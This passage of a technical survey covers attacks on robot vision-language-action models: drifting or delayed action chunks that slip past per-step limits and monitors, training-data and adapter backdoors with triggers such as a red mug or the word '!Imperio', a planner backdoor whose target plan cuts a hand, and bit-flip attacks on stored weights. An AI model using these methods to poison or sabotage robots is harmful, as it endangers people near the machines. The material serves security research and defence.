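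The attack was much more effective when each reply contained four movements instead of one, and more movements per reply increased the effect further until it levelled off. When the dot appeared only 5 cm from the object, the attack often failed because too little of the movement remained for the drift to build up. The smooth curve served to hide the error. A constant addition worked about as well because the damage came from the accumulated size of the error.

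### Altered by the attacker or by the model

An authentication tag on a chunk does not protect against SilentDrift, because the poisoned model itself outputs the drifting movements and the server then tags them as genuine.

Two other attacks from 2026 also work through the model. *BadWAM* (2026) concerns world-action models, which predict how the scene will change and how the robot should move. The attacker makes small changes to the camera images, and the model returns a chunk of actions that is wrong mainly in particular movements and at particular steps. The paper explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot alter the actions after the model produces them. Puthumanaillam and colleagues redirected VLAs by changing only the text of the instruction.

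*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to tampering with the chunk itself. In simulation, the researchers let π0 produce a normal chunk and then added a smooth drift to its movements. Success fell from 92.7% to 83.1%, a much smaller loss than in SilentDrift. The two studies used different amounts and timings of drift, so the results do not show that altering a chunk directly is the weaker attack. Their runtime monitor raised success to 90.1%, but the researchers exclude any change made after the monitor has examined the chunk.

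| Study | What the attacker changes | Would a tag on the reply expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues, prompt attacks | The request to the model | No, the request needs its own tag |
| Shaikh and colleagues, output attacks | The reply from the model | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Training data, plus a red dot in view | No |
| *BadWAM* | Camera images | No |
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | The instruction | No |
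| Yu and colleagues | The chunk, before the monitor examines it | Yes, if the change comes after tagging |

None of these experiments altered a VLA's chunk on its way across a network to a physical arm. The risk of such an attack is inferred from the vacuum study, which demonstrates interception on a real robot, and from the simulations, which show what small numerical changes can do.

### An illustration: 4 mm at a time

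Suppose a robot arm is lifting a cup towards a shelf, and its controller rejects any sideways movement of more than 5 mm in one step. The model returns a chunk of eight movements that barely go sideways. An attacker shifts each one a further 4 mm to the left. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Left, from the model (mm) | Left, after tampering (mm) | Extra displacement so far (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
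| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 24 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 32 |

Every movement stays within the 5 mm limit, but the hand ends up 32 mm to the left of its intended position. That could leave the cup half off the shelf.

A limit on the total sideways movement in each chunk would catch this attack. The original chunk moves the hand 4 mm to the left and the altered one moves it 36 mm, so a controller that allowed 20 mm per chunk would accept the first and reject the second before the arm moved. An attacker who knew the limit could add 2 mm per step instead, for a total of 20 mm, and do the same to the next chunk. The limit would also block a legitimate reach of 40 mm to one side. To catch slow drift, the controller has to add up movements over more than one chunk or check the hand's actual position against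 a boundary.

New camera images may let the model correct the error. If the robot stops after each chunk and sends a new image, the model can detect that the hand is 32 mm too far left and move it back. But if the attacker alters the correcting chunk too, the hand ends up 32 mm off again, even if the model's correction was perfect. The correction also comes too late if the arm has already knocked something over or let go of the cup.

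Many robots request the next chunk before they finish the current one, which delays the correction. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) calculates that if a reply takes $d$ steps to arrive and the robot carries out $e$ movements from each chunk, every movement relies on an image between $d$ and $d + e$ steps old. If the robot in the example requests its next chunk as it starts the altered one, the image shows none of the drift, so the model does not correct it. A second altered chunk can then take the hand 64 mm off course.

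Using only part of each chunk reduces the damage. *VLALagBench* (2026) gives the example of a robot that receives ten movements, carries out five and replaces the rest with a newer chunk. If the robot with the cup replaced each chunk after four steps, the attacker could add only 16 mm before the switch. This works only if the next reply arrives by the time the robot finishes those four steps.

Running a long chunk to its end can make a robot fail even without an attacker. In one test in *vla.cpp* (2026), which describes software for running VLAs, the robot succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when it carried out 16 movements before using new feedback, but in 19 of 50 attempts when it carried out 50 movements.

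### Delayed chunks

An attacker who cannot read or alter a protected message may still be able to delay it. The effect depends on what the robot does while it waits. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) distinguishes robots that hold their position until the reply arrives from those that keep carrying out the movements they already have.

Ordinary delays vary widely. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) estimates them for the model π0 controlling a robot at 50 movements a second. A fast server on the same Wi-Fi 7 network replies in about 8 milliseconds, less than the time of one movement. A slow cloud service reached over 4G takes about 273 milliseconds, or the time of 13 movements. On such a connection, a user could easily mistake a tenth of a second of delay added by an attacker for poor reception.

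A robot mainly loses time by waiting if the objects it handles stay put. *vla.cpp* reports that ALOHA, a two-armed robot set-up, still succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 attempts at every added delay, up to two seconds per chunk. With only ten attempts at each delay, the test could have missed a small effect.

Robots can tolerate less delay when they handle moving objects. In *DynamicVLA* (2026), when a chunk of movements arrives late, the robot discards the movements whose time has passed and carries out the rest. Each chunk contained 20 movements, and a reply normally took about six steps. Adding up to four steps of delay had little effect, but with longer delays the robot ran out of movements before the next chunk arrived, and its success rate fell.

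Old camera images can make a robot fail more often even if it never has to wait. Yu and colleagues gave π0 delayed images with current readings from the arm, so the two came from different moments. In simulation, its success rate fell from 92.6% to 76.2%, a larger drop than their altered chunks caused.

### Replayed and dropped chunks

The effect of a replayed chunk depends on how the model expresses movements. If they are relative, the arm repeats the motion from its current position. A chunk that lifts a cup by 65 mm would lift it another 65 mm when replayed, possibly into the underside of a shelf. If the movements are absolute positions, the arm would instead return to where it had been.

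Numbering requests lets a robot detect a replayed reply but not a delayed one, because a late reply still matches its request. The robot also needs to discard any reply that arrives after a deadline measured by its own clock.

When an attacker drops a chunk, a robot that waits for the next one stays where it is. A robot that keeps moving uses up its remaining movements, and what it does next depends on its software. If the software repeated a final movement of 10 mm forward 20 times a second, the arm would advance 200 mm every second with no new instruction. If the dropped chunk contained a correction for an arm that was off course, the arm continues on the old path until another reply gets through.

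An attacker who controls the messages in both directions could carry out a covert attack by altering the movements while replaying old images to the model. Yu and colleagues tested image replay separately by freezing the camera view while the simulated arm kept moving. Their monitor triggered a safe stop in every trial. It did not try to recover the task because it had no fresh image to work from.

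## From late 2024: models poisoned before they reach the robot

The SilentDrift backdoor was already in the model's weights when the robot started work, so the attacker didn't have to tamper with a message or a server. Since late 2024, researchers have planted similar backdoors that make a robot arm drop what it is holding, freeze in place or carry out a different task.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

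A robot model usually learns from recordings of tasks done correctly. Training compares the model's movements with the recorded ones and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. An attacker can add recordings that contain a trigger and harmful movements. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, write the quantity that training then minimises as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[\ell(f(x),\, y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{poison}}\left[\ell(f(x'),\, y^*)\right]$$

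The first term is the model's average error on clean recordings, where $x$ is the images and instruction and $y$ is the correct movement. The second is its average error on recordings with the trigger, $x'$, where the attacker chooses the movement that counts as correct, $y^*$. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The two terms hardly conflict, because the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of recording. A large network can learn to put the cup on the shelf normally but drop it when a blue mug is in view.

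An attacker can put a backdoor into a clean model without running the training. A company that wants a robot for its own kitchen or warehouse often fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of recordings. Some of those recordings may come from a public collection, and a few poisoned ones can add a backdoor. Developers also download adapters, small files of extra weights that change how a large model behaves without replacing it, and a single poisoned adapter can add a backdoor too.

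Normal tests miss the backdoor because they don't include the trigger. The buyer doesn't know whether the trigger is a mug, a word or a coloured dot, so they can't practically test every possibility.

### What the success rates measure

The clean-task success rate is the share of tasks that a poisoned model completes when the trigger is absent. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack succeeds when the trigger is present, but researchers define success differently.

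Suppose an unpoisoned model puts a cup on a shelf in 90 of 100 trials, with or without a mug in view. A poisoned version succeeds in 88 of 100 trials without the mug and in 9 of 100 with it. It drops the cup, as the attacker wanted, in 30 of the 91 failures with the mug in view. The clean-task success rate is 88%. The attack success rate is 91% if every failure counts and 30% if only a dropped cup counts.

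*BadVLA* (2025), a study of backdoors in VLAs, uses a formula that also takes clean performance into account, and Zhou and colleagues adopted it. For the cup, it gives

$$\left(1 - \frac{9}{90}\right) \times \frac{88}{90} = 0.88$$

The first factor is the share of normal success that the trigger eliminates, and the second is the share that the poisoned model keeps when there is no trigger. A low score can therefore mean that the poisoning made the model worse even without the trigger. In one *BadVLA* test, the robot failed every time the trigger appeared, but the score was only 87.5% because success without the trigger had fallen from 80% to 70%.

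### Five attacks on robot arms

In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested a backdoor on a physical arm, whereas earlier robot backdoors had worked only in simulators. *BadVLA* followed in 2025 with the first backdoor made for VLAs. Later that year, in *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to open its gripper on cue. In February 2026, Zhou and colleagues introduced INFUSE, an attack meant to survive later fine-tuning. In July 2026, in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) showed that it takes few recordings to disable a small, cheap robot arm.

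| Attack | Model | Trigger | Poisoned share of training data | Success without trigger | Attack success | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanRobot | moondream2, added to a planner-based robot | Yellow CD | Half | 53% | 17% | Real UR3e arm |
| BadVLA | OpenVLA | Pixel block, red mug or red stick | Attacker controls the training itself | 93–100% | 96–98% | Simulation |
| DropVLA | OpenVLA | Red circle in the image | 0.31% | 99% of the normal rate | 98.7% | Simulation |
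| DropVLA | π0-fast | Blue cube | 4% | Not reported | 20% | Real Franka arm |
| INFUSE | OpenVLA | Blue mug | Not stated in the main text | 95% | 95.3% | Simulation |
| INFUSE | OpenVLA | Everyday objects, such as a blue mug | Not stated in the main text | 28.3% | 79.8% | Real Franka arm |
| smolVLA study | smolVLA | The word "!Imperio" | 3 of 323 recordings | About 50% | Every task failed | Real SO-101 arm |

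The attack rates are not directly comparable, because TrojanRobot and DropVLA count only the behaviour the attacker wanted, BadVLA and INFUSE use the formula above, and the smolVLA study counts completed tasks.

In TrojanRobot, the attacker inserted a small extra model between the robot's planner and its vision model, without changing the robot's own models. The planner sent the names of objects to the vision model, which located them. When a yellow CD was in view, the extra model swapped the names, so "put rubbish in bin" became "put bin in rubbish". It had learned from only 270 examples and performed poorly with new scenes and wordings. Wang, Pan and colleagues reached average success rates of 35% to 56% with other versions, but those used GPT-4o with a hidden written instruction to look for the trigger, so they are examples of a malicious component in the robot's software rather than of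 corrupted weights.

In *BadVLA*, the attacker is a company that trains models for customers. It first trains the part of the VLA that processes images, so that a picture with the trigger produces very different internal values from the same picture without it. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, the similarity between the two fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The company then freezes that part and trains the rest of the model only on clean recordings, so the rest never learns to handle the values the trigger produces. When the trigger appears, the arm starts normally, then strays and misses its grasp. The attacker cannot choose how the robot fails.

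### Opening the gripper on cue

DropVLA gives the attacker that choice for a single action. In simulation, the red circle appeared as soon as the arm had lifted an object past a set height, and an attack counted as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. The training set had 432 recordings, so a poisoned share of 0.31% is one or two recordings.

Xu, Li and colleagues marked the gripper as open for eight movements in a row, rather than at a single moment, because VLAs learn in chunks. Training cuts each recording into overlapping windows of eight movements, so an isolated change could teach the model conflicting things about the same moment.

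A word was a much less reliable trigger than the circle when few recordings were poisoned. With 5% of the recordings poisoned, adding "carefully" to the instruction opened the gripper every time. At 0.31%, the success rate averaged 31% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points. That spread suggests that the backdoor worked in one run and hardly at all in the other two.

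The circle's position also mattered. When the researchers moved it from its fixed place in the corner of the image to the centre, the success rate of the model trained on the circle alone fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. On a real robot, the camera's view shifts as the arm moves, so a cube on the table doesn't stay in one place in the image. Xu, Li and colleagues think this is why the attack worked in only 20% of 200 trials on the Franka arm. An attacker might do better by training with the cube in many positions, but the researchers did not test that.

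### Three recordings on a real arm

Bühler and Schutera's robot had to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. The poisoned recordings took no extra work with the robot, because they made each one from a clean recording by repeating its first image, putting "!Imperio" in front of the instruction and replacing every movement with the same fixed pose.

After training with three such recordings, the arm failed in all 90 trials with the trigger word, going to the fixed pose instead of reaching for the brick. One poisoned recording cut successes to 6 in 90, but the arm still moved roughly towards the brick, so an owner could easily mistake the failures for ordinary clumsiness. The trigger word had always come first in training, but it also worked in the middle or at the end of the instruction.

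Part of the drop came from the trigger word rather than the poisoning. An unpoisoned model succeeded in about half of its trials with normal instructions but in only 25 of 90 when the instruction included "!Imperio", probably because it had never seen such a word. The backdoor's effect is therefore the fall from 25 successes to 6 or none, which is still large. The study covered one task, one trigger and one small model.

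### Surviving the owner's fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean recordings can overwrite a backdoor, so a model's owner may accidentally weaken one that an attacker planted before release. Zhou and colleagues looked for weights that fine-tuning barely touches by measuring the average size of the weight changes in each part of the model. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the arm's joints and produce its movements. Their attack, INFUSE, trains the backdoor into the stable parts and freezes everything else.

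In simulation, INFUSE had an attack success rate of 95.3% on OpenVLA after clean fine-tuning. Poisoning the whole model gave a rate of 42.2%, and poisoning only the parts that change most during fine-tuning gave 10.8%. INFUSE also worked on two other VLAs, π0.5 (85.9%) and SpatialVLA (91.7%).

The two papers disagree about whether BadVLA's backdoor survives fine-tuning. *BadVLA* reports attack success of 71% to 100% on new tasks after fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 31.7% for the same attack on OpenVLA. They argue that BadVLA depends on the attacker having some influence over the owner's fine-tuning, which an outside supplier normally wouldn't have. If so, their lower figure is the better guide for someone who downloads a model and trains it privately.

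INFUSE's result on the real arm is weaker than it looks from the 79.8% figure, because the arm often failed at its tasks even without the trigger. When asked to pick up an object and put it in a box, it succeeded in 18% of trials without the trigger and 2% with it. The clearest evidence comes from the task of knocking objects over, where success fell from 44% to 8% with the trigger.

### Why poisoned reasoning did not reach the wheels

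A planner's output has to pass through other software before anything moves. In *From Prompt to Physical Action* (April 2026), Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested where in that process a backdoor has to act. Their robot car received commands in JSON, the labelled text format that the ChatGPT vacuum also used. They poisoned adapters for four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 300 poisoned and 500 clean examples. The trigger phrase, "robot car", was meant to make the car turn left whatever the user had asked for.

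In the first version, the model wrote a short sentence such as "Move forward", and the software then prompted it again for the JSON command. The poisoned examples linked the trigger "robot car" to the sentence "Turn left". The trigger changed the sentence, but the model usually still produced JSON that matched the user's original request, so the car went where the user wanted. The program that drives the wheels reads only the JSON, and no poisoned example had linked the trigger to a JSON command.

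In the second version, the examples linked the trigger directly to the JSON for a left turn. The attack then succeeded in about 83% of trials on average, while the models carried out over 93% of ordinary commands correctly. The attack worked in simulation and on a real car. The left-turn command was in the right format, so the rest of the software accepted it.

The extra step is not a reliable defence, because an attacker who knows the robot's command format can poison that instead. The false sentence would probably have got through too if the second step had converted it to JSON without access to the user's request.

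Xie and Wei-Kocsis also had a second language model compare each command with the request before the car moved. This cut attack success to about 20% but raised the delay from under one second to eight or nine seconds. The check is easier here than it would be for a VLA's table of numbers, because "move forward" and a left turn clearly don't match.

### MuTRAP: a clean model in the cloud and a poisoned add-on

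The text of a plan can be enough when the robot carries it out directly. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, a paper accepted for the 2026 robotics conference IROS, attacked planners of this kind without changing the large model on the server. Each robot in their design has its own soft prompt, a short series of learned numbers that adapts the shared model to a particular job. The server's model $F_W$ receives the soft prompt $P$, the user's request $x$ and, during an attack, a trigger word $\tau$:

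$$\text{plan} = F_W(P \oplus x \oplus \tau)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means the pieces are joined. The attacker corrupts only $P$, so a cloud provider that checked its own weights $W$ would find them intact.

The team poisoned 10% of the training data for each trigger and tested seven open models, from GPT-2 Large to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. With a trigger such as "herical", the models produced the harmful steps at rates of 97.3% to 100%. The target plan was to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. The score gives equal credit for each step, so a plan that only found and grabbed the knife would score two thirds.

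Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of plans were free of the harmful step, but this figure doesn't measure whether the plans were good. The team tested that separately in a household simulator for five of the models. On average, the poisoned versions completed slightly more tasks than the clean ones, but success rates on individual tasks changed a great deal. Llama 2's success at "work on computer" fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at "watch TV" rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A buyer who had results from a clean version might notice such changes, but most buyers have no such results.

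An attacker who chose trigger words carelessly could also give the backdoor away. When the team trained GPT-2 Large with ten trigger words picked by hand or at random, other unusual words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. The model had apparently learned to react to any odd word in that position. Choosing the triggers with an optimisation method cut this rate to 2.5%, and each of the ten triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time.

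Al Nahian and colleagues also ran the attack on a real robot arm on a wheeled base. The request "serve apple herical" led to a plan that ended with a toy knife cutting a toy hand. This shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but they give no success rate for the physical robot. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes a demonstration by the same team that used the letters "CF" as the trigger.

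### How likely an attacker is to get access

The attacker's first task is to get poisoned data or weights into something that a robot's owner will use.

| Attack | What the attacker has to do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| DropVLA, smolVLA study | Get a few recordings into the training data | Someone has to choose those recordings |
| JSON commands | Publish a poisoned adapter | A developer has to choose it over others |
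| MuTRAP | Train the soft prompt or supply its data | The robot's maker has to hire or trust the attacker |
| BadVLA | Run the customer's training | The attacker has to own or break into a training company |
| INFUSE | Change a base model before its release | The attacker has to work for or break into the model's developer |
| TrojanRobot | Add a component to the robot's software | The attacker has to build or maintain that software |

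Contributing poisoned data is probably the easiest route, because public collections accept outside contributions. Bühler and Schutera point out that LeRobot's community collection contained 481 datasets with about 22,900 recordings. Poisoning 1% of it would take about 230 recordings, which an attacker could make by editing existing ones. It is unknown whether the backdoor would work at that scale. Earlier research found that about 250 poisoned samples were enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes. If VLAs behave the same way, the share of data an attacker needs to poison would shrink as collections grow.

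Attacks through a supplier are also realistic. Patel reports that Adnan Siraj Rakin, who co-wrote MuTRAP, said "many robotics companies don't train their own LLMs" and may use a model trained by someone else. Attackers have already compromised software suppliers. In 2024, a contributor who had spent about two years earning the trust of the XZ Utils project hid a backdoor in that widely used compression tool. That December, attackers got into the release process of Ultralytics, which publishes popular versions of the YOLO object-recognition software, and released versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Both attacks planted malicious code rather than poisoned weights, but someone with the same access to a robotics company could have replaced a model file.

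Some attackers could poison a model after it has been trained. The flaw in LeRobot's policy server could have let a stranger overwrite stored weights, and researchers have planted backdoors by flipping bits in a computer's memory.

The attacker also has to present the trigger. A visitor can put a mug on a counter, and a passer-by may be able to say a word near an open microphone, but both need to be near the robot or have help from someone who is. If the trigger is a common object, it can also set off the backdoor when the attacker isn't there, which could hurt someone or lead the owner to discover the backdoor.

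The researchers planted all of these backdoors in their own models, and none of the studies reports a poisoned model in a robot in real use. This is only weak evidence that there are none. If a robot already fails half of its tasks, people may not suspect its weights when it drops a cup, and few owners could trace the failure to a training recording that a stranger contributed. A digital signature would show who released the weights, but the signer may not know that the training data was poisoned.

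## 2026: weights changed in the memory of a running machine

A model with clean training data and a valid signature can still change after a server has loaded it. Its weights are held in memory as binary digits, and a bit flip, which turns one digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, changes a weight. The file on disk stays correct, so a check at loading would not detect the change. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) showed that three well-chosen flips can make a simulated robot arm fail every task in a test.

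### How a computer stores a weight

Neural networks usually learn their weights as floating-point numbers, which take up 16 or 32 binary digits each. To save memory, engineers often round them to 8-bit integers before putting a model to use. The weights in one row of the network share a scale $s$, and the computer stores each weight $w$ as an integer $q$ between −128 and 127:

$$w = s \times q, \qquad s = \frac{\text{largest weight in the row, ignoring its sign}}{127}$$

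With a scale of 0.01, the stored value 5 means 0.05. In binary, 5 is 00000101, where the eight digits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The effect of a flip depends on which digit changes.

| Worth of the flipped digit | New stored value | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 13 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 21 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 37 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 69 | 0.69 |
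| −128 (the sign bit) | −123 | −1.23 |

Even the worst of these flips leaves the weight within the row's normal range, because with a scale of 0.01 the largest weight in the row is 1.27. A flip can change a floating-point number much more, because some of its digits encode an exponent. In one common 16-bit format, flipping the top digit of the exponent would turn 0.05 into about 3,277.

Integer storage therefore protects a model fairly well against accidental bit flips. When Gao and colleagues flipped ten or more random bits in a VLA with 16-bit weights, the model produced invalid numbers. With 8-bit integer weights, 300 random flips changed its movements by about 0.004, compared with a typical movement of 0.804.

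### Three chosen flips

The attacker in the study knows the whole model, including every stored weight, and has a few sample images from the robot's work. The attacker uses these to estimate which bit flips would change the arm's movements most. The attack does not change the instruction, the camera images or the training data.

The researchers tested the attack on OpenVLA in four sets of simulated tasks.

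| Set of tasks | Success before the attack | Chosen flips that cut success to 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 88.0% | 3 |
| Object | 80.0% | 5 |
| Goal | 83.3% | 2 |
| Long | 50.0% | 1 |

On the Spatial tasks, the success rate was 80% after 300 random flips. The average over five random sets of flips was 90%, so the random flips probably did no harm. After three chosen flips, none of the 50 attempts succeeded, so the true success rate was probably below about 7%.

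Three flips changed each movement by 0.105, which Gao and colleagues call modest, although a typical movement of this model measured only 0.169. They attribute the complete failure to errors that build up over the roughly 200 steps of an attempt. If each step had only a 1% chance of an error that ruined the task, the robot would get through 200 steps about 13% of the time ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$).

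Feedback would normally correct some of these errors, but here the altered weights also compute the corrections, so the model may respond wrongly to each new image too. The Long tasks take the most steps and failed after a single flip, which fits this explanation. But the unaltered model already failed half of them, so the flip had fewer successes to eliminate.

The attack also worked in a second simulator with a different robot. Three flips cut the success rate for moving one object near another from 58.3% to 12.5%, and ten cut it to zero. Storing the weights as 4-bit integers gave no protection, since two flips then made OpenVLA fail every attempt.

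An attacker may want to cause a particular mistake rather than general failure. In another test, three flips reversed the gripper command at 99% of steps while hardly changing the arm's movement. A robot with this fault might move its arm smoothly towards a shelf with its fingers open when they should be holding a cup. The researchers compared only individual replies in this test, so it is unclear what the robot would do over a whole task.

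### Models that refine their movements

The models π0 and π0.5 were much harder to disrupt. They produce each chunk of movements by starting from random numbers and refining them repeatedly, ten times in π0's case. Thirty chosen flips roughly halved π0's success rate, and about 100 cut it to zero. For π0.5, success fell from 93.3% to 66.7% after 30 chosen flips, 30.0% after 100 and zero after 300. After 300 random flips, it was 96.7%.

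Repeated refinement may shrink an error before it reaches the arm. Gao and colleagues disturbed the random numbers at the start and found that 16–38% of the disturbance remained in the final movement in π0, and 4–22% in π0.5. This is only suggestive, because the disturbance happens once, whereas an altered weight acts in every round of refinement. The researchers say that the test does not establish the cause.

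The figure of 100 flips also depends on the search method. With a cruder way of ranking the bits, π0 took about 1,000 flips to fail completely, so a better method than the paper's might need fewer than 100.

They also tried the attack on a real six-jointed arm, controlled by a version of π0.5 trained on real recordings, that had to put a block in a bowl. The unmodified model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in none after changes equivalent to flipping 100 chosen bits, and in 16 after changes equivalent to flipping 100 random bits. They used software to write the changed values into the model, so the experiment shows how altered weights affect a real arm, but not that an attacker could alter them through a memory fault.

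The random flips were also an imperfect control. Of the 100 chosen changes, 99 were in the layer that outputs the movements, and 96 flipped a sign bit. The random changes were spread over the whole model and all eight bit positions. A fairer control would have flipped random sign bits in the same layer.

### FlipVLA: a hidden trigger without retraining

A robot that fails every task soon attracts attention, so Gao and colleagues tried to choose flips that would take effect only when a checkerboard pattern was in view, like the triggers other researchers have planted through training. The attempt failed because, after 10 to 30 flips, the robot also failed every task without the pattern.

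*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that succeeded with 68 bit flips and a red mug as the trigger. The attack has two parts. One set of flips makes a single internal signal respond strongly only to the mug. A few more flips increase that signal's influence on the robot's movements. In one of the two models attacked, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the robot's success rate with the mug in view stayed at about 95% with either part alone and fell to 7.5% with both.

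The table shows success rates before and after the flips. Both models ran in simulation.

| Model and tasks | No added object: before | No added object: after | Red mug in view: before | Red mug in view: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 97.6% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 9.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 96.2% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 1.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 99.5% | 98.5% | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 95.0% | 94.5% | 75.5% | 2.0% |
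| GR00T N1.7, Spatial | 96.5% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 7.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, Goal | 98.0% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, Object | 98.5% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, Long | 90.0% | 91.0% | 77.5% | 5.5% |

In scenes without an added object, the task success rate never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. The attack success rate, calculated with nearly the same formula as in *BadVLA*, ranged from 90.22% to 100%.

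The mug itself set off the attack more reliably than its colour or shape alone. With mugs of other colours in view, the robot still succeeded in about 65% to 99% of attempts, and orange mugs caused most of the accidental failures. With a blue mug next to a red capsule, it succeeded in 95%. A half-size red mug still set off the attack, though less reliably.

Why this attack worked when the checkerboard attack did not is hard to tell, because the two differ in several ways. Dividing the attack into two parts probably helped, since the attack success rate was below 1% when Zhao and colleagues searched for flips that served both purposes at once. They also attacked 16-bit weights, in which a flip can make a much larger change than in an 8-bit integer. That format is fragile, and 68 random flips cut success to zero with or without the mug.

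Like π0 and π0.5, GR00T N1.7 builds its movements by repeated refinement, yet 68 bit flips were enough. The flips changed weights in the part that passes information from the vision and language model to the refinement stage. The extra robustness of π0 and π0.5 may therefore not extend to attacks that corrupt the input to the refinement stage.

The attacker needs full access to a copy of the model and has to prepare a separate attack for each model and set of tasks. The attacker can make the robot fail but cannot choose how it fails. Here too, the researchers wrote the flips into the model, so a real attacker would still need a way to make them in a machine's memory.

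### Flipping bits in real memory

The best-known attack that flips bits in memory is Rowhammer, which researchers discovered in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and arrange the cells in rows. Reading one row over and over makes charge leak from cells in nearby rows, and if enough leaks before the chip refreshes those cells, a bit flips. The attacker doesn't have to read or write the victim's data directly.

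Large models run mostly on graphics cards, which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They spent about 30 hours on each of four memory banks (sections of a chip) and got eight flips in total. They found none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card with a different kind of memory.

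The team attacked five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Before the attack, the best of them classified about 80% of test images correctly. Flipping the top bit of a single weight's exponent cut every model's accuracy to about 0.1% or less. Of the four flips the team tried, two hit that bit, and the other two hit less important bits and had almost no effect.

The team could not choose which memory cell would flip, so they first looked for weak cells and then arranged for the victim's model to be loaded over one of them, trying up to 50 positions. This is enough when almost any large change to a weight does damage. Gao and colleagues' attack is harder to carry out, because it needs particular digits of particular weights to lie over weak cells, and each cell has to flip in the right direction.

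Later attacks revealed many more weak cells. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures for the A6000 with error correction switched off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined image-recognition models |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Access to the memory of the card and the host computer |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Full control of the host computer |
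| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Access to the memory of the card and the host computer |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Full control of the host computer, even with error correction on |

About one memory cell in 500 million is weak at GPUHammer's rate, and about one in 75,000 at GPUThor's. An attacker who needs to flip three exact bits would still have to place all three on weak cells, though flips in several other bits may do similar damage. Gao and colleagues do not claim that anyone could cause the 100 to 300 flips that π0 and π0.5 required.

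FlipVLA would be harder still, because eight of its 68 flips are in a single two-byte weight. GPUThor produced nearly 190,000 flips on four types of card, but the densest clusters were two groups of three flips within 16 bytes.

An attacker may also be able to change the weights without hammering them directly. The four attacks of 2026 corrupt page tables, the records of where each program's data is in memory. With one wrong entry, a program can reach data that belongs to other programs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that both GDDRHammer and GeForge gained read and write access to the card's memory and the host's. An attacker with that access could overwrite any number of weights, so making 300 changes would be hardly any harder than making three. None of the four attacks targeted a robot model, so this is an inference from the access they gained.

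GDDRHammer can lead to "complete compromise of the machine", according to its co-author Andrew Kwong, quoted in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. It works only if the IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of the host's memory a graphics card can reach, is off, which is the default on many computers. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on.

The researchers found weak cells in most of the 25 cards they tested with GDDR6 memory, according to Tom's Hardware. They found no bit flips in the newer memory types GDDR6X and GDDR7. GPUThor also produced no flips on several newer Nvidia cards, including some that use GDDR6.

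### Whether an attacker can share the robot's memory

The attacks that tamper with another customer's data require the attacker's data to be in the same memory bank as the victim's. That can happen when a cloud company lets several customers take turns on one card, which is called time-slicing. Each customer's data can stay in memory between turns. In a common set-up, a turn lasts 250 milliseconds by default, which is long enough for an attacker to flip bits in a model that is waiting for its next turn.

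Two other arrangements prevent this. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU divides a card's memory so that customers never share a bank, and its confidential computing mode assigns whole cards to one customer. A robotics company that rents an entire card is also safe from other customers' programs on it. None of the studies shows how many policy servers run on time-sliced cards, so it is unknown how many robots another customer could reach this way.

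A company with its own card still has to consider the programs it runs there, such as a downloaded package that contains malicious code. If that code has the same rights as the policy server, it can overwrite the weights directly, as an intruder could have done through the LeRobot flaw. Rowhammer matters more when the code has few rights, because the code can use it to get around those limits. Gao and colleagues had a similar case in mind, in which a computer near the robot also runs an untrusted program.

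### Error-correcting memory

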